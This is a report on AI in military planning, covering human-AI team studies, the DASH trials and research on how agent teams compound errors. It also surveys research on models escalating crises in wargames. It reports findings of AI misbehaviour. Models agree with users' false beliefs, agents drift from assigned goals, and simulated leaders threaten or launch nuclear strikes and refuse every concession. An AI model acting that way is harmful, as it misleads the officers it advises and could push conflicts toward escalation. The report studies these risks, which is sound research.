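A human-AI team can do better than people alone (augmentation) without doing better than both people alone and the AI alone (synergy). *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people who saw the AI's answers 69%. Augmentation was 14 points, but synergy was minus 4, so people would have scored higher by accepting every AI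 answer. When the same set-up was used with photographs of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%, a synergy of 9 points.

None of the DASH events has published quality scores for all three arms:

| Event | People alone | AI alone | People and AI together |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Baseline run | Three times as many valid solutions as people, similar errors | Decisions seven times as fast |
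| DASH 2, July 2025 | 16 minutes, 3 options | 8 seconds, 10 options, similar accuracy | Crews competed, but no separate score published |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | About 19 minutes, 48% valid | Under a minute, 97% valid for the best tool | Operators used the tools, but no score published |
| MASH, May 2026 | One tasking in 50–60 minutes (one crew) | No figure published | Five or six taskings in about the same time (same crew) |
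| DASH, July 2026 | Baseline runs, no figures published | No figure published | Runs with the tools, no figures published |

The missing score matters most in DASH 3. Suppose a crew reviews 100 options from the best tool, 97 of them valid, and replaces two of the three invalid options and ten of the valid ones with its own plans. If 48% of the crew's own plans are valid, the final set contains 87 + (0.48 × 12), or about 93 valid plans. That is almost double the crew's unaided score but slightly worse than the software's output. A trial that compared the team only with people alone would show the large gain but not the loss. The real crews may have done much better than this. One lieutenant called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point, which suggests that people could improve them.

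An army might reasonably accept a team that scores below the software. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that augmentation is a suitable measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. They add that people may be worth including if they catch rare but very serious errors, even when the AI is more accurate on average. A plan that sends a tanker ten minutes late and a plan that bombs a hospital might each count as one invalid option, but preventing the second is worth losing several good plans. A trial would have to weight errors by their consequences to show this benefit, and the DASH percentages apparently do not.

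### What civilian experiments have found

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments statistically. The one by Vaccaro and colleagues covered 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had all three arms. They measured each difference with Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. This allows a test marked in percentages to sit beside one marked for quality. From 370 such comparisons, they found that:

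- teams did better than people alone, with g = 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74);
- teams did worse than the better of the two alone, with g = −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07).

The results varied widely between experiments, partly depending on the task. Teams did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone when the task was to choose between fixed options (g = −0.27), but did better when it was to create something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). Only 34 of the 370 comparisons involved creating, so this gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

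Military planning includes both creating, such as drafting a way to take the bridge, and deciding, such as choosing between the road and the boats. So there is some reason to expect more from a staff that drafts courses of action with software than from a commander who picks from a ranked list. But the people in these experiments included doctors, students and online workers, and their tasks were very different from planning for a battalion, so the results may not apply.

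Who was better at the task to begin with mattered even more. When people outperformed the AI, the team did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the team did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). A person made the final decision in almost all of these experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the machine. If DASH 3's figures are right, it belongs with the experiments where the AI was better, since the software far outperformed the people at that task. The people may therefore have had trouble telling which of its options to reject.

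### Do newer models change the result?

Most of the AI in the 2024 review was not generative, so results for language models might be different. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers, read them and extract the numbers. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. The new review covered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the first review. Human-AI teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35).

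The second number is less certain because it rests on only 171 comparisons from 54 experiments. Most studies still don't test the AI by itself. Removing the outlying experiments shrank the loss to −0.20 but didn't reverse it. The review also included only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the models were probably well behind those of late 2026. Better models should help people more, but they also raise the score a team has to beat.

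Teams did better on both measures when people and AI divided the work, for instance by handling different sub-tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this finding is exploratory, since the studies with divided work may have differed in other ways. On a battalion staff, the software might check fuel, gun ranges and bridge weights while officers judge what the enemy commander will do. The usual alternative is for the software to produce a whole plan, which a person accepts or rejects.

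Poor results may also reflect how researchers ran the experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and found that most overlooked features that help people learn, such as telling them whether their answers were right. Studies that gave people this feedback along with AI explanations tended to show positive synergy, whereas explanations without feedback were associated with negative synergy. An explanation may make advice more persuasive without helping people judge it. A training centre could give battalion staffs the feedback these experiments lacked, but operational and strategic planners seldom get any.

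In the clearest recent counter-example, people could talk with the AI. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed the answers of 667 people to questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People alone got 55.5% right and GPT-4o, a 2024 model, got 71%, but the two together did better than either. People improved even on questions that the AI could not solve by itself, so they were not simply copying its answers. As in DASH 1, participants worked alone first and with AI afterwards, but Riedl and Weidmann checked additional data and found that practice did not explain the gain.

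Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to an older experiment in which people received the AI's advice and an explanation but could not reply. The gains came almost entirely from accepting correct advice. On every question the AI got wrong, people with the advice did worse than people without it. A ranked list of weapons resembles this one-way advice, while the exchange of comments and revised plans in COA-GPT is closer to a conversation. Unlike most military planning problems, though, all the questions had known answers.

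In the conversations, the people who did worst alone gained the most, and gains were largest on the hardest questions. If planning works the same way, DASH 3 was likely to show the software at its most helpful, because the problems were hard and the operators were working outside their specialty. An experienced staff working in its own field should then expect a smaller improvement.

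## Why can a team behave unpredictably when each part looks sound?

The Air Force's trials mostly scored people and software separately. But a human-AI team can produce a bad plan even when every person and program does its job properly, because the fault can lie in how they work together.

Suppose the corps above the battalion at the bridge commands several divisions and wants two of them across the river by the weekend. Its staff gives the problem to an AI agent, the planner, which delegates parts of it to three subagents. One works out sustainment (fuel, ammunition and transport), one chooses targets to strike, and one plans collection (where drones and other sensors should look). The planner merges their results into a course of action (COA), which the staff edits. This arrangement comes from a scenario in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*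 (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026). Richard and colleagues reasoned about how such a system might fail but did not test one, so the evidence has to come mainly from experiments outside the military.

### Small variations accumulate

Say the planner takes 20 steps, each building on the one before, and each step has a 98% chance of being sound. The chance that all 20 are sound is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

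so about one plan in three contains at least one unsound step. A tester who checked the steps one at a time would still conclude that the planner was very reliable.

This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, so an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another. If errors are linked, the same 2% error rate produces a different pattern. At one extreme, all the errors occur in the same plans, so 98% of plans are flawless and 2% are wrong at every step. At the other, no plan contains more than one error, and only 60% of plans are flawless. Both cases average 0.4 bad steps per plan. A commander therefore can't tell from the 98% accuracy per step whether to expect frequent small faults or rare disasters.

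Language models make linked errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models make more mistakes when their earlier mistakes are in the text they are working from. Asking them to check their work did not fully solve the problem. Hiding older steps helped, but an AI planner needs Tuesday's troop movements to calculate Thursday's fuel. The problem may be smaller in newer models. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites experiments by Sinha and colleagues with look-ups and running sums. It reports that larger models have the same problem, but that it disappears when a model reasons at length before answering.

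*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents that carry out long tasks, describes the idea that errors occur independently as a useful starting assumption, not a confirmed law. The findings it gathered suggest that runs tend to either go well or go badly off course, and that researchers cannot yet reliably predict what triggers the bad ones.

Steps can also vary between runs without any of them being wrong. The planner may send fuel by road in one run and by rail in the next. Both may work, but they lead to different timings and targets, and eventually to different plans.

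### Valid parts can conflict

Each subagent has to work around limits that the others may not know about:

| Part of the plan | Workable days for the crossing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainment | Thursday or Saturday | Another corps has the railway on Friday |
| Strikes | Thursday or Friday | The refuelling aircraft leave on Saturday |
| Collection | Friday or Saturday | The surveillance drones are under repair until Friday |

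Any two of the three parts (fuel, strikes and drone flights) could be scheduled for the same day, but no day works for all three. If each subagent picks a day and returns only a finished plan, the planner may merge a fuel schedule for Saturday with strikes for Thursday and drone flights for Friday. A specialist who checked any one part would find nothing wrong with it. The plans could also conflict on location, with fuel waiting in the north for a division while the strikes clear the division's path in the south.

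Giving all three subagents the same day at the start would expose this conflict, because at least one could not comply. But the planner can set only the assumptions that somebody thought to list.

Richard and colleagues inferred this kind of failure. The nearest large experiment, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising agents. On a planning task in the computer game Minecraft, where each step depends on earlier ones, every arrangement of several agents did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. On financial analysis, which can easily be split into separate parts, several agents under a coordinator did 80.8% better than one.

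The Minecraft agents failed mainly because they used their fixed computing budget to coordinate with each other. One agent looked up a recipe and another checked an inventory that everyone could already see, when a single agent could have done the whole job in three moves. So the experiment is better evidence that dividing interdependent work hurts performance than that valid parts contradict each other. The models date from 2025, and a larger budget might reduce the loss. A campaign plan combines features of both tasks. Subagents can study fuel stocks and enemy radars separately, but the choice of crossing day depends on both.

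More discussion between the subagents might not solve this. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026), some failures occurred because agents left information out of their messages, but others occurred because agents used complete messages badly. A single compact message could work as well as an exchange of questions and answers. The tasks were artificial, so it is unclear how far the findings apply to planning.

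### Errors gain authority as agents pass them on

The collection subagent has weak evidence about where the enemy's reserve is. It assigns a 55% probability to a quarry and 45% to a wood. Its form has room for only one location, so it enters the quarry. The strike subagent plans an attack on the quarry. The planner's summary then states that the strikes will destroy the reserve, and the staff reads that the divisions will cross without facing it. Because the form left out the 45% chance that the reserve was in the wood, every later document looked more certain than the evidence allowed.

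Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, named this problem and tested a partial remedy. In every model they tested, an agent was less overconfident when the previous agent passed on a signal of its uncertainty along with its decision. But *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) warns that a number can lose its link to the claim it describes as it is passed on. For example, the 55% that described the reserve's location could end up in the commander's briefing as the chance that the whole plan will work.

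False claims can also circulate. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted one false claim in groups of agents and tracked how many came to rely on it. Depending on how they connected the agents, the claim eventually reached between 82% and 100% of them. Xie and colleagues' model predicts that a claim will start to spread when

β × ρ > δ

where β is the chance that one message passes the claim on, δ is the chance that an agent drops it in a given round, and ρ measures how densely the agents are connected. For a planner that exchanges messages with three subagents, ρ is √3, or about 1.7. If β is 30%, each agent would have to drop the claim more than half the time in every round to stop it spreading. In the experiments, the estimated chance of dropping it was never above 2.5%.

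Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, found a much milder effect when an error started with one agent. They gave groups of agents questions that required combining facts from several documents. False information in one agent's input lowered the accuracy of the final answers by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with 16 to 27 points when it was in the input that all the agents shared. The two studies measured different things, since agents can repeat a false claim without the final answer depending on it. For the corps, a wrong fuel figure that reaches one subagent is probably less dangerous than an outdated map that all three use.

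Agents built on the same model may have the same blind spots, which Richard and colleagues list as a risk of relying on one or two suppliers. If three independent checkers each miss a certain error 20% of the time, all three miss it in 0.8% of cases. If a shared blind spot makes them miss it in the same cases, all three miss it 20% of the time, and the second and third checkers add nothing.

Kim and colleagues report that errors were amplified 17.2 times when agents worked separately and 4.4 times when they worked under a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused. The groups failed at tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

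### A change of priority can have two explanations

The planner orders the bridging engineers to move from the northern crossing to the southern one. The order would be the same whether the planner was responding to a new report of enemy tanks in the north or had misread the commander's intent. The commander wanted to get both divisions across by the weekend and keep the route open for supplies. If the planner took this as a request for the fastest crossing, it would choose the south, even though the southern road cannot carry supply trucks for long.

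Richard and colleagues point out that the confusion then spreads down the chain of command. The divisions change their plans to match, and by Wednesday dozens of sensible orders all depend on one unexplained choice. Asking the planner for its reasons may not help, because a language model can write a plausible justification for either version. A better check is to run the planner several times with the new report and several times without it. If the engineers usually go south in both cases, the report was not the reason the planner sent them there.

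In experiments cited by Richard and colleagues, including work by Arike and colleagues in 2025, agents gradually drifted from their assigned goals under pressure or during long tasks. But whether a staff could distinguish this drift from a reasonable response to new intelligence is still a matter of inference.

### How a first draft affects the staff

The staff receives the merged COA as a finished draft, perhaps before any officer has sketched an alternative. People tend to stay close to the first figure or idea they meet, which psychologists call anchoring. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment in which 312 people recruited online saw a number either before or after the information they needed for an estimate. Their estimates moved on average 51% of the way from that number to the true value when the number came first, and 68% when it came afterwards. The stated effect size (0.52)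 is smaller than these averages and their spread would imply, so the effect's exact strength is uncertain.

This experiment used numbers rather than AI-written plans. Still, it suggests that officers could take a simple precaution by finishing mission analysis and sketching their own COAs before they open the planner's draft.

Evidence that AI narrows the options people consider is thinner. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), people played a game in which they could take a guaranteed reward or give it up. They gave it up in 10.6% of cases when there was no prediction of their choice, 26.7% when an AI had supposedly predicted it, and 36.6% when a human expert supposedly had. A forecast from a respected source, whether AI or human, may therefore make people act as if some of their options had closed. But this game is very different from a military staff comparing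 river crossings, so the effect may not carry over to planning.

### When the AI agrees with the staff

An officer who prefers the northern crossing might ask the planner to list its advantages, and will probably get a good list. The list may be accurate and still leave the officer worse informed, because nobody asked about the southern crossing.

Models also tend to agree with people who are wrong. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that models agreed with a user's incorrect belief 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1% across models. It made little difference whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert. The wording of a prompt may matter more. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), the tested model gave in to the user's view 93% of the time when the prompt was casual, 5% when it was neutral and 2% when it had an expert framing. These rates vary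 too much between models and phrasings to apply to a military AI planner, but an army could measure its planner's rate by presenting the same false belief in different words.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested how a chatbot's agreement affects people's reasoning. They asked 557 people to find the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, with a chatbot supplying further examples. The rule was that all the numbers were even, but a tempting guess is that they go up by two. If the chatbot replies with 8-10-12, the example fits both rules, so it supports the guess without testing it. With an ordinary chatbot, 5.9% of people found the rule, compared with 29.5% when the examples were unrelated to their guess. Users of the ordinary chatbot still became more confident. Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that even a perfectly rational person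 would be misled this way if they mistook the examples for independent evidence.

When the chatbot had instructions to contradict people's guesses, 14.1% of people found the rule, still well below 29.5%. So an officer may learn more by not telling the planner which crossing they favour than by asking it to argue against their choice.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the main evidence on the other side. Its 1,500 participants made decisions in 30 kinds of task, including investing, forecasting and sharing money. Each person said which way they were leaning, then either talked to an AI or did not. The AI gave 63% more arguments for the person's view than against it. Yet among people who started with opposite leanings, those who talked to the AI ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who did not. The AI users' accuracy also improved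 slightly on questions with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82.3% expected people to move further apart.

Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that people learned something from the conversations and allowed for the flattery. The results probably differ because the AI supplied different things. In the number game, people depended on it for examples, and it chose examples that suited their guess. In the decision tasks, it also supplied facts and some opposing arguments. A staff that asks the planner about river depths and road capacity is closer to the decision tasks, while a staff that asks it to support a crossing already chosen is closer to the number game.

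Advice may also have no effect. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment that recruited 150 people for each of three groups. One group talked to ChatGPT, one to another person and one to nobody before deciding how to split money they might win in a lottery. Neither kind of advice changed how people split the money.

Even the encouraging result has a drawback for a planning staff, which is supposed to compare COAs that really differ. If an officer who favours the north and one who favours the south both consult the same AI planner, and their views converge, the commander may see two versions of one plan. Conlon and Schwardmann did not study groups, so this too is an inference.

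### What happens when software does the coordinating

Before the corps had a planner, its officers coordinated the parts of a plan themselves. The logistics officer would ask the air planner which day the strikes were for, and they would notice that their dates clashed, much as somebody noticed the problem with the guns during the battalion's wargame. Once the planner merges the parts, these conversations may stop. Richard and colleagues infer that this also removes a check on the plan. An officer can still read the merged plan for contradictions, but other people no longer have to explain their parts.

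Editing can introduce contradictions. Suppose an officer changes the crossing from Thursday to Friday in the merged document. The fuel schedule still assumes Thursday, and nothing on the page shows that the two lines are connected. The staff could instead ask the planner to redo the plan for Friday, but the new run may also change things that officers had already approved, such as the route through the village. They must then review everything again or trust that nothing important has changed. Software can list the lines that changed, but unchanged lines that no longer fit the plan may be more dangerous.

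### Two staffs and two opposing sides

Two neighbouring corps may use the same planner for the same river. Suppose it recommends the northern crossing in 60% of runs, the southern in 30% and a central one in 10%. The chance that two separate runs agree is

0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46

so the two staffs will get different crossings more often than not. Both plans may be good, but each may count on the same company of bridging engineers. Richard and colleagues describe a similar case, in which two staffs receive different plans and neither has made a mistake. The shared tool could make matters worse if each staff assumes that the other has received the same answer. Running the planner once and sharing the result would avoid the mismatch, though both corps would then share any error in it.

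A different problem arises if the enemy also has a planner. The corps wants to cross where the enemy has no reserve, and the enemy wants its reserve wherever the corps will cross. If the reserve is in the north, the corps' planner recommends crossing in the south. The enemy's sensors spot the engineers moving, and its planner recommends sending the reserve south. When the reserve moves, the corps' planner recommends crossing in the north. No pair of positions satisfies both sides, so the cycle can continue as long as each side sees and reacts to the other.

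Every recommendation in this cycle is a sensible reply to the latest information. A planner would easily pass a test against an enemy with no strategy of its own, like the one in the COA-GPT experiment. In the field, each reversal would burn fuel, tire troops and expose the engineers on the road. Human staffs can react to each other in the same way, but they need hours to produce new orders, which limits how often they can change plans. Faster planners might order a second move before the trucks have finished the first.

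One solution in game theory is to choose the crossing partly at random so that the enemy can't predict it. Some variation between runs would then be useful. But if both sides used similar models, each might be able to predict the other by asking its own planner what it would do in the enemy's place. All of this is based on a simple theoretical model, not on observing real staffs, and it doesn't cover whether AI advice makes escalation more likely.

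### Are human staffs any more predictable?

Human staffs have most of these problems too. Officers given the same task write different plans, become attached to their first idea, and pass on guesses that others treat as facts. The Center for Army Lessons Learned found that hurried units skip steps and that early errors grow. In DASH 3, fewer than half of the options people produced were viable. An AI planner that gets everything right in 67% of runs might still be better than the staff it helps.

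Engineers can also record every search, message and intermediate result in the software, and run it on the same problem 100 times. A human staff couldn't repeat a problem this way, because people would remember their earlier answers. If 67 of the software's 100 runs are sound, the true rate is probably between about 58% and 76%.

Richard and colleagues describe the limits of logging and repetition. A log shows which reports the planner read before it moved the engineers, but not which of them caused the move. A replay usually feeds the planner its recorded inputs, so it reproduces one past run without showing how the live system would respond. If the planner has added to its memory since Tuesday, it is no longer quite the same system that was recorded then. Variation between runs can also hide the effects testers are looking for. Richard and colleagues cite a finding that, for seven out of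 ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effects were smaller than the normal differences between runs.

Testers can still predict some of a group's behaviour from its parts if they measure the right thing. Yu and colleagues predicted which set-ups would suffer most by measuring how each agent responded to faulty input and combining the results according to who passed work to whom. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings averaged 0.84, where 1 would be perfect, compared with 0.47 for a method that ignored the intermediate steps. Kim and colleagues' statistical model explained only 37% of the variation in performance but picked the best way of organising the agents in 87% of new cases. Xie and colleagues traced where each claim came from, which kept a false claim from taking hold in at least 89% of runs.

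These methods cover the planner and its three subagents better than the corps staff, because none of the three experiments had people editing the agents' work. An engineer can rerun the subagents with the crossing set for Friday, but cannot replay the officer's decision to change the date.

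## Does AI advice make strategy more prone to escalation?

Escalation is a rise in the intensity of a conflict, for example from threats to force, or from conventional to nuclear weapons. In simulated crises, language models have often escalated, and some have launched nuclear attacks. But the results depend heavily on how researchers set up the simulation, and nearly all come from models acting alone, whereas in a real crisis a person would normally decide whether to follow the model's advice.

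### The first experiments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated eight invented countries, all controlled by the same language model in each run. On each of 14 simulated days, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. GPT-3.5 then described the consequences to the countries before the next day. Rivera and colleagues tested five models and three starting points (peace, an invasion and a cyberattack), running each model ten times from each starting point.

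All five models escalated initially, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the two weeks. The countries also built up their armed forces, although they could have disarmed. Nuclear strikes were much rarer. When the simulation started peacefully, they made up about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never chose one. They made up about 7% of the actions of GPT-4-Base, which lacks the extra training that makes models safer and better at following instructions.

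*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a wargame. The experts, in 48 teams, advised the US president in a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. Halfway through, an AI-enabled weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately, 80 times for each configuration. In each run, the model wrote the discussion for a whole team of advisers.

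GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The models recommended holding fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also recommended letting the AI weapon pick targets more often, so the models were not simply more aggressive. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their choices, which makes the models poor substitutes for particular people.

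### Newer models in nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. The 30 actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a score, such as 450 for the first use of tactical nuclear weapons (smaller weapons for battlefield use) and 1,000 for all-out war, but the models saw only descriptions of the actions.

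Over 21 games and 329 turns, no model chose any of the eight concessions on the list. In 95% of the games, at least one side reached 450 or above. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because of a rule that simulated accidents by randomly replacing some actions with more extreme ones.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further when it had a deadline. In open-ended games, its highest action typically scored 175, which is nuclear posturing, and it lost every time. In games with a time limit, its highest action typically scored 900, and it won 75% of them. Payne used different scenarios for the two conditions, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. Still, a tester who had run only the open-ended games would have concluded that GPT-5.2 was a cautious adviser.

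*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models with single questions instead of games. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation, and the researchers varied which country the model was advising. Eight models answered each version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. Some of the researchers work for Scale AI, which sells the planning system Thunderforge and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

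In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers. The models recommended threatening nuclear use much more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

Payne's 95% and this 2% are closer than they look, because Payne counted whole games and the benchmark counts single answers. An average game had about 16 turns, and both players made a choice in each. If every choice had a 2% chance of being a nuclear attack, nearly half of such games would include one. The rest of the gap must come from differences in the models, the scenarios or the rules.

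### How the set-up changes the result

In Payne's game, the side that takes the more extreme action generally gains territory in proportion to the difference between the two actions, and a large enough lead wins. The rules therefore reward escalation, and a model could learn this from the results of earlier turns. Its refusal to make concessions may partly come from having learned how to win.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, found a similar effect in a wargame about a border dispute between two nuclear powers. At first, the AI players set their own agendas and found ways out of the crisis. They did so again when League and Dawson gave one side more tactical nuclear weapons. But when League and Dawson gave that side an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear. They suggest that the objective may matter more than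 the model's own disposition. But they ran each version only a few times, and their players wrote their own moves instead of picking from a menu. They acknowledge they can't tell which of these differences from Payne's design mattered.

Multiple-choice questions can leave out the advice a model would otherwise give. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their escalation questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. On arms control, where the original options were to cooperate or not, they chose it in 14 of 24, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Across all the topics, most of the alternatives that models proposed were close to their usual answers. Of the other 12, eight were milder or more cooperative and four were more forceful.

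The scoring scale matters too. Rivera and colleagues sorted actions into six levels of severity and scored each action with the formula

score = 2^level − 4

which gives −2 for de-escalation, 0 for neutral actions, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear strike. One nuclear strike therefore counts as much as five non-violent escalations. From the peaceful start, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 without a single act of violence. Llama-2-Chat averaged only 4.4, although nearly 3% of its actions were violent or nuclear. GPT-4 scored higher partly because it took about three times as many actions, and the points add up. Which model was more dangerous depends on whether one is more worried about frequent provocations or rare attacks.

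On Payne's scale, a strategic nuclear threat scores 850, so it counts as passing the 450 mark for tactical nuclear use even if nobody fires a weapon. The 95% figure may therefore include games in which the two sides only made threats.

Small changes to a model's settings or instructions can greatly reduce escalation. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran the peaceful version of Rivera and colleagues' game with a small model from Mistral, ten times for each change. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, cut the average escalation score by up to 48%. Telling the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut it by 57% and eliminated nuclear strikes. They conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security work are premature.

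Elbaum and Panter's result is encouraging, but it also shows that fewer than 50 words of added instructions can change a model's behaviour. Different instructions of the same length could presumably raise the escalation score. They also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, which matters because a country that gives in to every demand would get a very low escalation score.

Versions of a model can differ as much as models from different companies. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) asked models to answer, on a scale from 0 to 100, whether to order a military intervention. Varying the costs and benefits in five basic scenarios produced 640 questions, and each model answered each question 100 times. GPT-4o mini's average answer was 35, while the larger GPT-4o's was 2. High public support and a good chance of victory each raised GPT-4o mini's score by more than 20 points.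 Among the costs, expected civilian deaths had the least effect.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most warlike model in Chupilkin's test, with an average of 39. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) got a different result in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, which put more than 66,000 questions, based on 400 scenarios, to seven models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o recommended significantly less escalation than Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B. The two tests' results are consistent for GPT-4o but not for Claude, and neither test would be a safe basis for choosing an adviser.

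The advice also varies with the country asking for it. In the 2025 benchmark, models often recommended less force to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. In the 2026 benchmark, models recommended nuclear threats or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. Some of this variation reflects countries' different nuclear policies rather than bias. In a sample of answers for China, a quarter mentioned China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

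Current models may still treat countries differently. Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 whether to destroy a missile battery, which would save 1,000 civilians on its own side but kill 1,000 on the other. It ordered the strike in none of 32 runs when the civilians on the other side were American and in 27 of 32 when they were Chinese. Claude Opus 5.5, from the same company, did not show this pattern. The test is too small and informal to establish much about either model, but an army could easily repeat it on its own system.

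### The same question can get different answers

Models often give different answers when asked the same question again. In the 2026 benchmark, all five runs gave the same answer to only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of the escalation questions, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or attack in some runs and neither in others. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the order of the options each time, but this probably explains little of the variation, because the models showed only a weak preference for particular positions in these questions.

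A model can be consistent and still recommend escalation. Gemini gave the same answer all five times on 72% of the escalation questions, more than any other model. It also recommended using nuclear weapons most often.

Free-text answers also vary. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) tested whether five models' recommendations differed in meaning or only in phrasing. For all five, the differences went far beyond phrasing. GPT-4 was the least consistent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent. Answers varied less when the question concerned a specific incident, probably because there were fewer reasonable responses.

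In a 2026 summary of this work, Jensen and colleagues add that rewording the prompt can change the decision. They cite another study in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

This variation is a problem for a staff because a single answer does not reveal it. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20% of runs and officers ask it the same question on five separate days, there is a 67% chance that it will recommend the threat at least once. An officer who already favours a threat could keep asking until the model recommended one, then show the commander only that answer. The commander would have no way of knowing that the model recommends something else in 80% of runs.

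### What happens when a person makes the decision?

None of the experiments above measured whether a model's advice changed a person's decision in a crisis. Lamparth and colleagues' experts played without AI help, and Jensen and colleagues list studies of people working with models as future research. The closest military experiment appears to be *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with members of the public. Both groups had help from either an algorithm or a human analyst. The study suggests, without claiming proof, that the cadets' training makes them more likely to use such help appropriately. Participants had to identify a target, a task that usually has a right answer, so the result may not apply to a choice between threatening and negotiating.

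The civilian experiments described earlier gave conflicting results on whether talking to an AI changes people's decisions, so it is unclear how much a model's tendency to escalate would influence a commander.

Some researchers think that models have a real tendency to escalate and that commanders could absorb it. Rivera and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that models may have picked it up from academic writing, which covers how countries escalate more than how they stop. Jacquelyn Schneider, one of those researchers, was still concerned in September 2026, when she and McSpadden discussed why models tend to escalate once the stakes are open-ended (*War Games and the Limits of AI for Airmen*, 2026).

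A model could make strategy more prone to escalation even if no one accepts its most extreme advice. If it lists a nuclear threat as one of three options, the threat starts to look like a normal thing to consider. Jensen and colleagues warn that decision-support tools could help normalise nuclear threats in this way. A commander who thinks the model's plan is too aggressive may also settle on something milder than that plan but harsher than anything the staff would have proposed without it.

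Sceptics reply that a model's behaviour in a game is weak evidence of how it would advise under real constraints. A model playing an imaginary leader works from a few pages of background and faces no real consequences, whereas one in a headquarters would also have to account for legal limits and allies' views, and officers would question its answers. Jensen and colleagues accept that the instructions, documents and tools given to such a model could change its behaviour. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that even a model able to imitate human decision-making would capture how odd real people are. If Cohen is right, a game between two models is also a poor guide to how a real enemy would react.

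This objection is right about the numbers, and nobody should expect real staffs using AI to cross the nuclear threshold in 95% of crises. But not all real constraints encourage restraint. A headquarters has a mission to accomplish and usually a deadline, and models became much more aggressive under these two conditions in League and Dawson's game and in Payne's.

It is also hard to say whether models are more aggressive than people, because Payne's games and both of Jensen and colleagues' benchmarks had no human players. Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with people, but the results were mixed and the models are now old. A more useful experiment would give a model's advice to some expert teams but not others, then compare their decisions.

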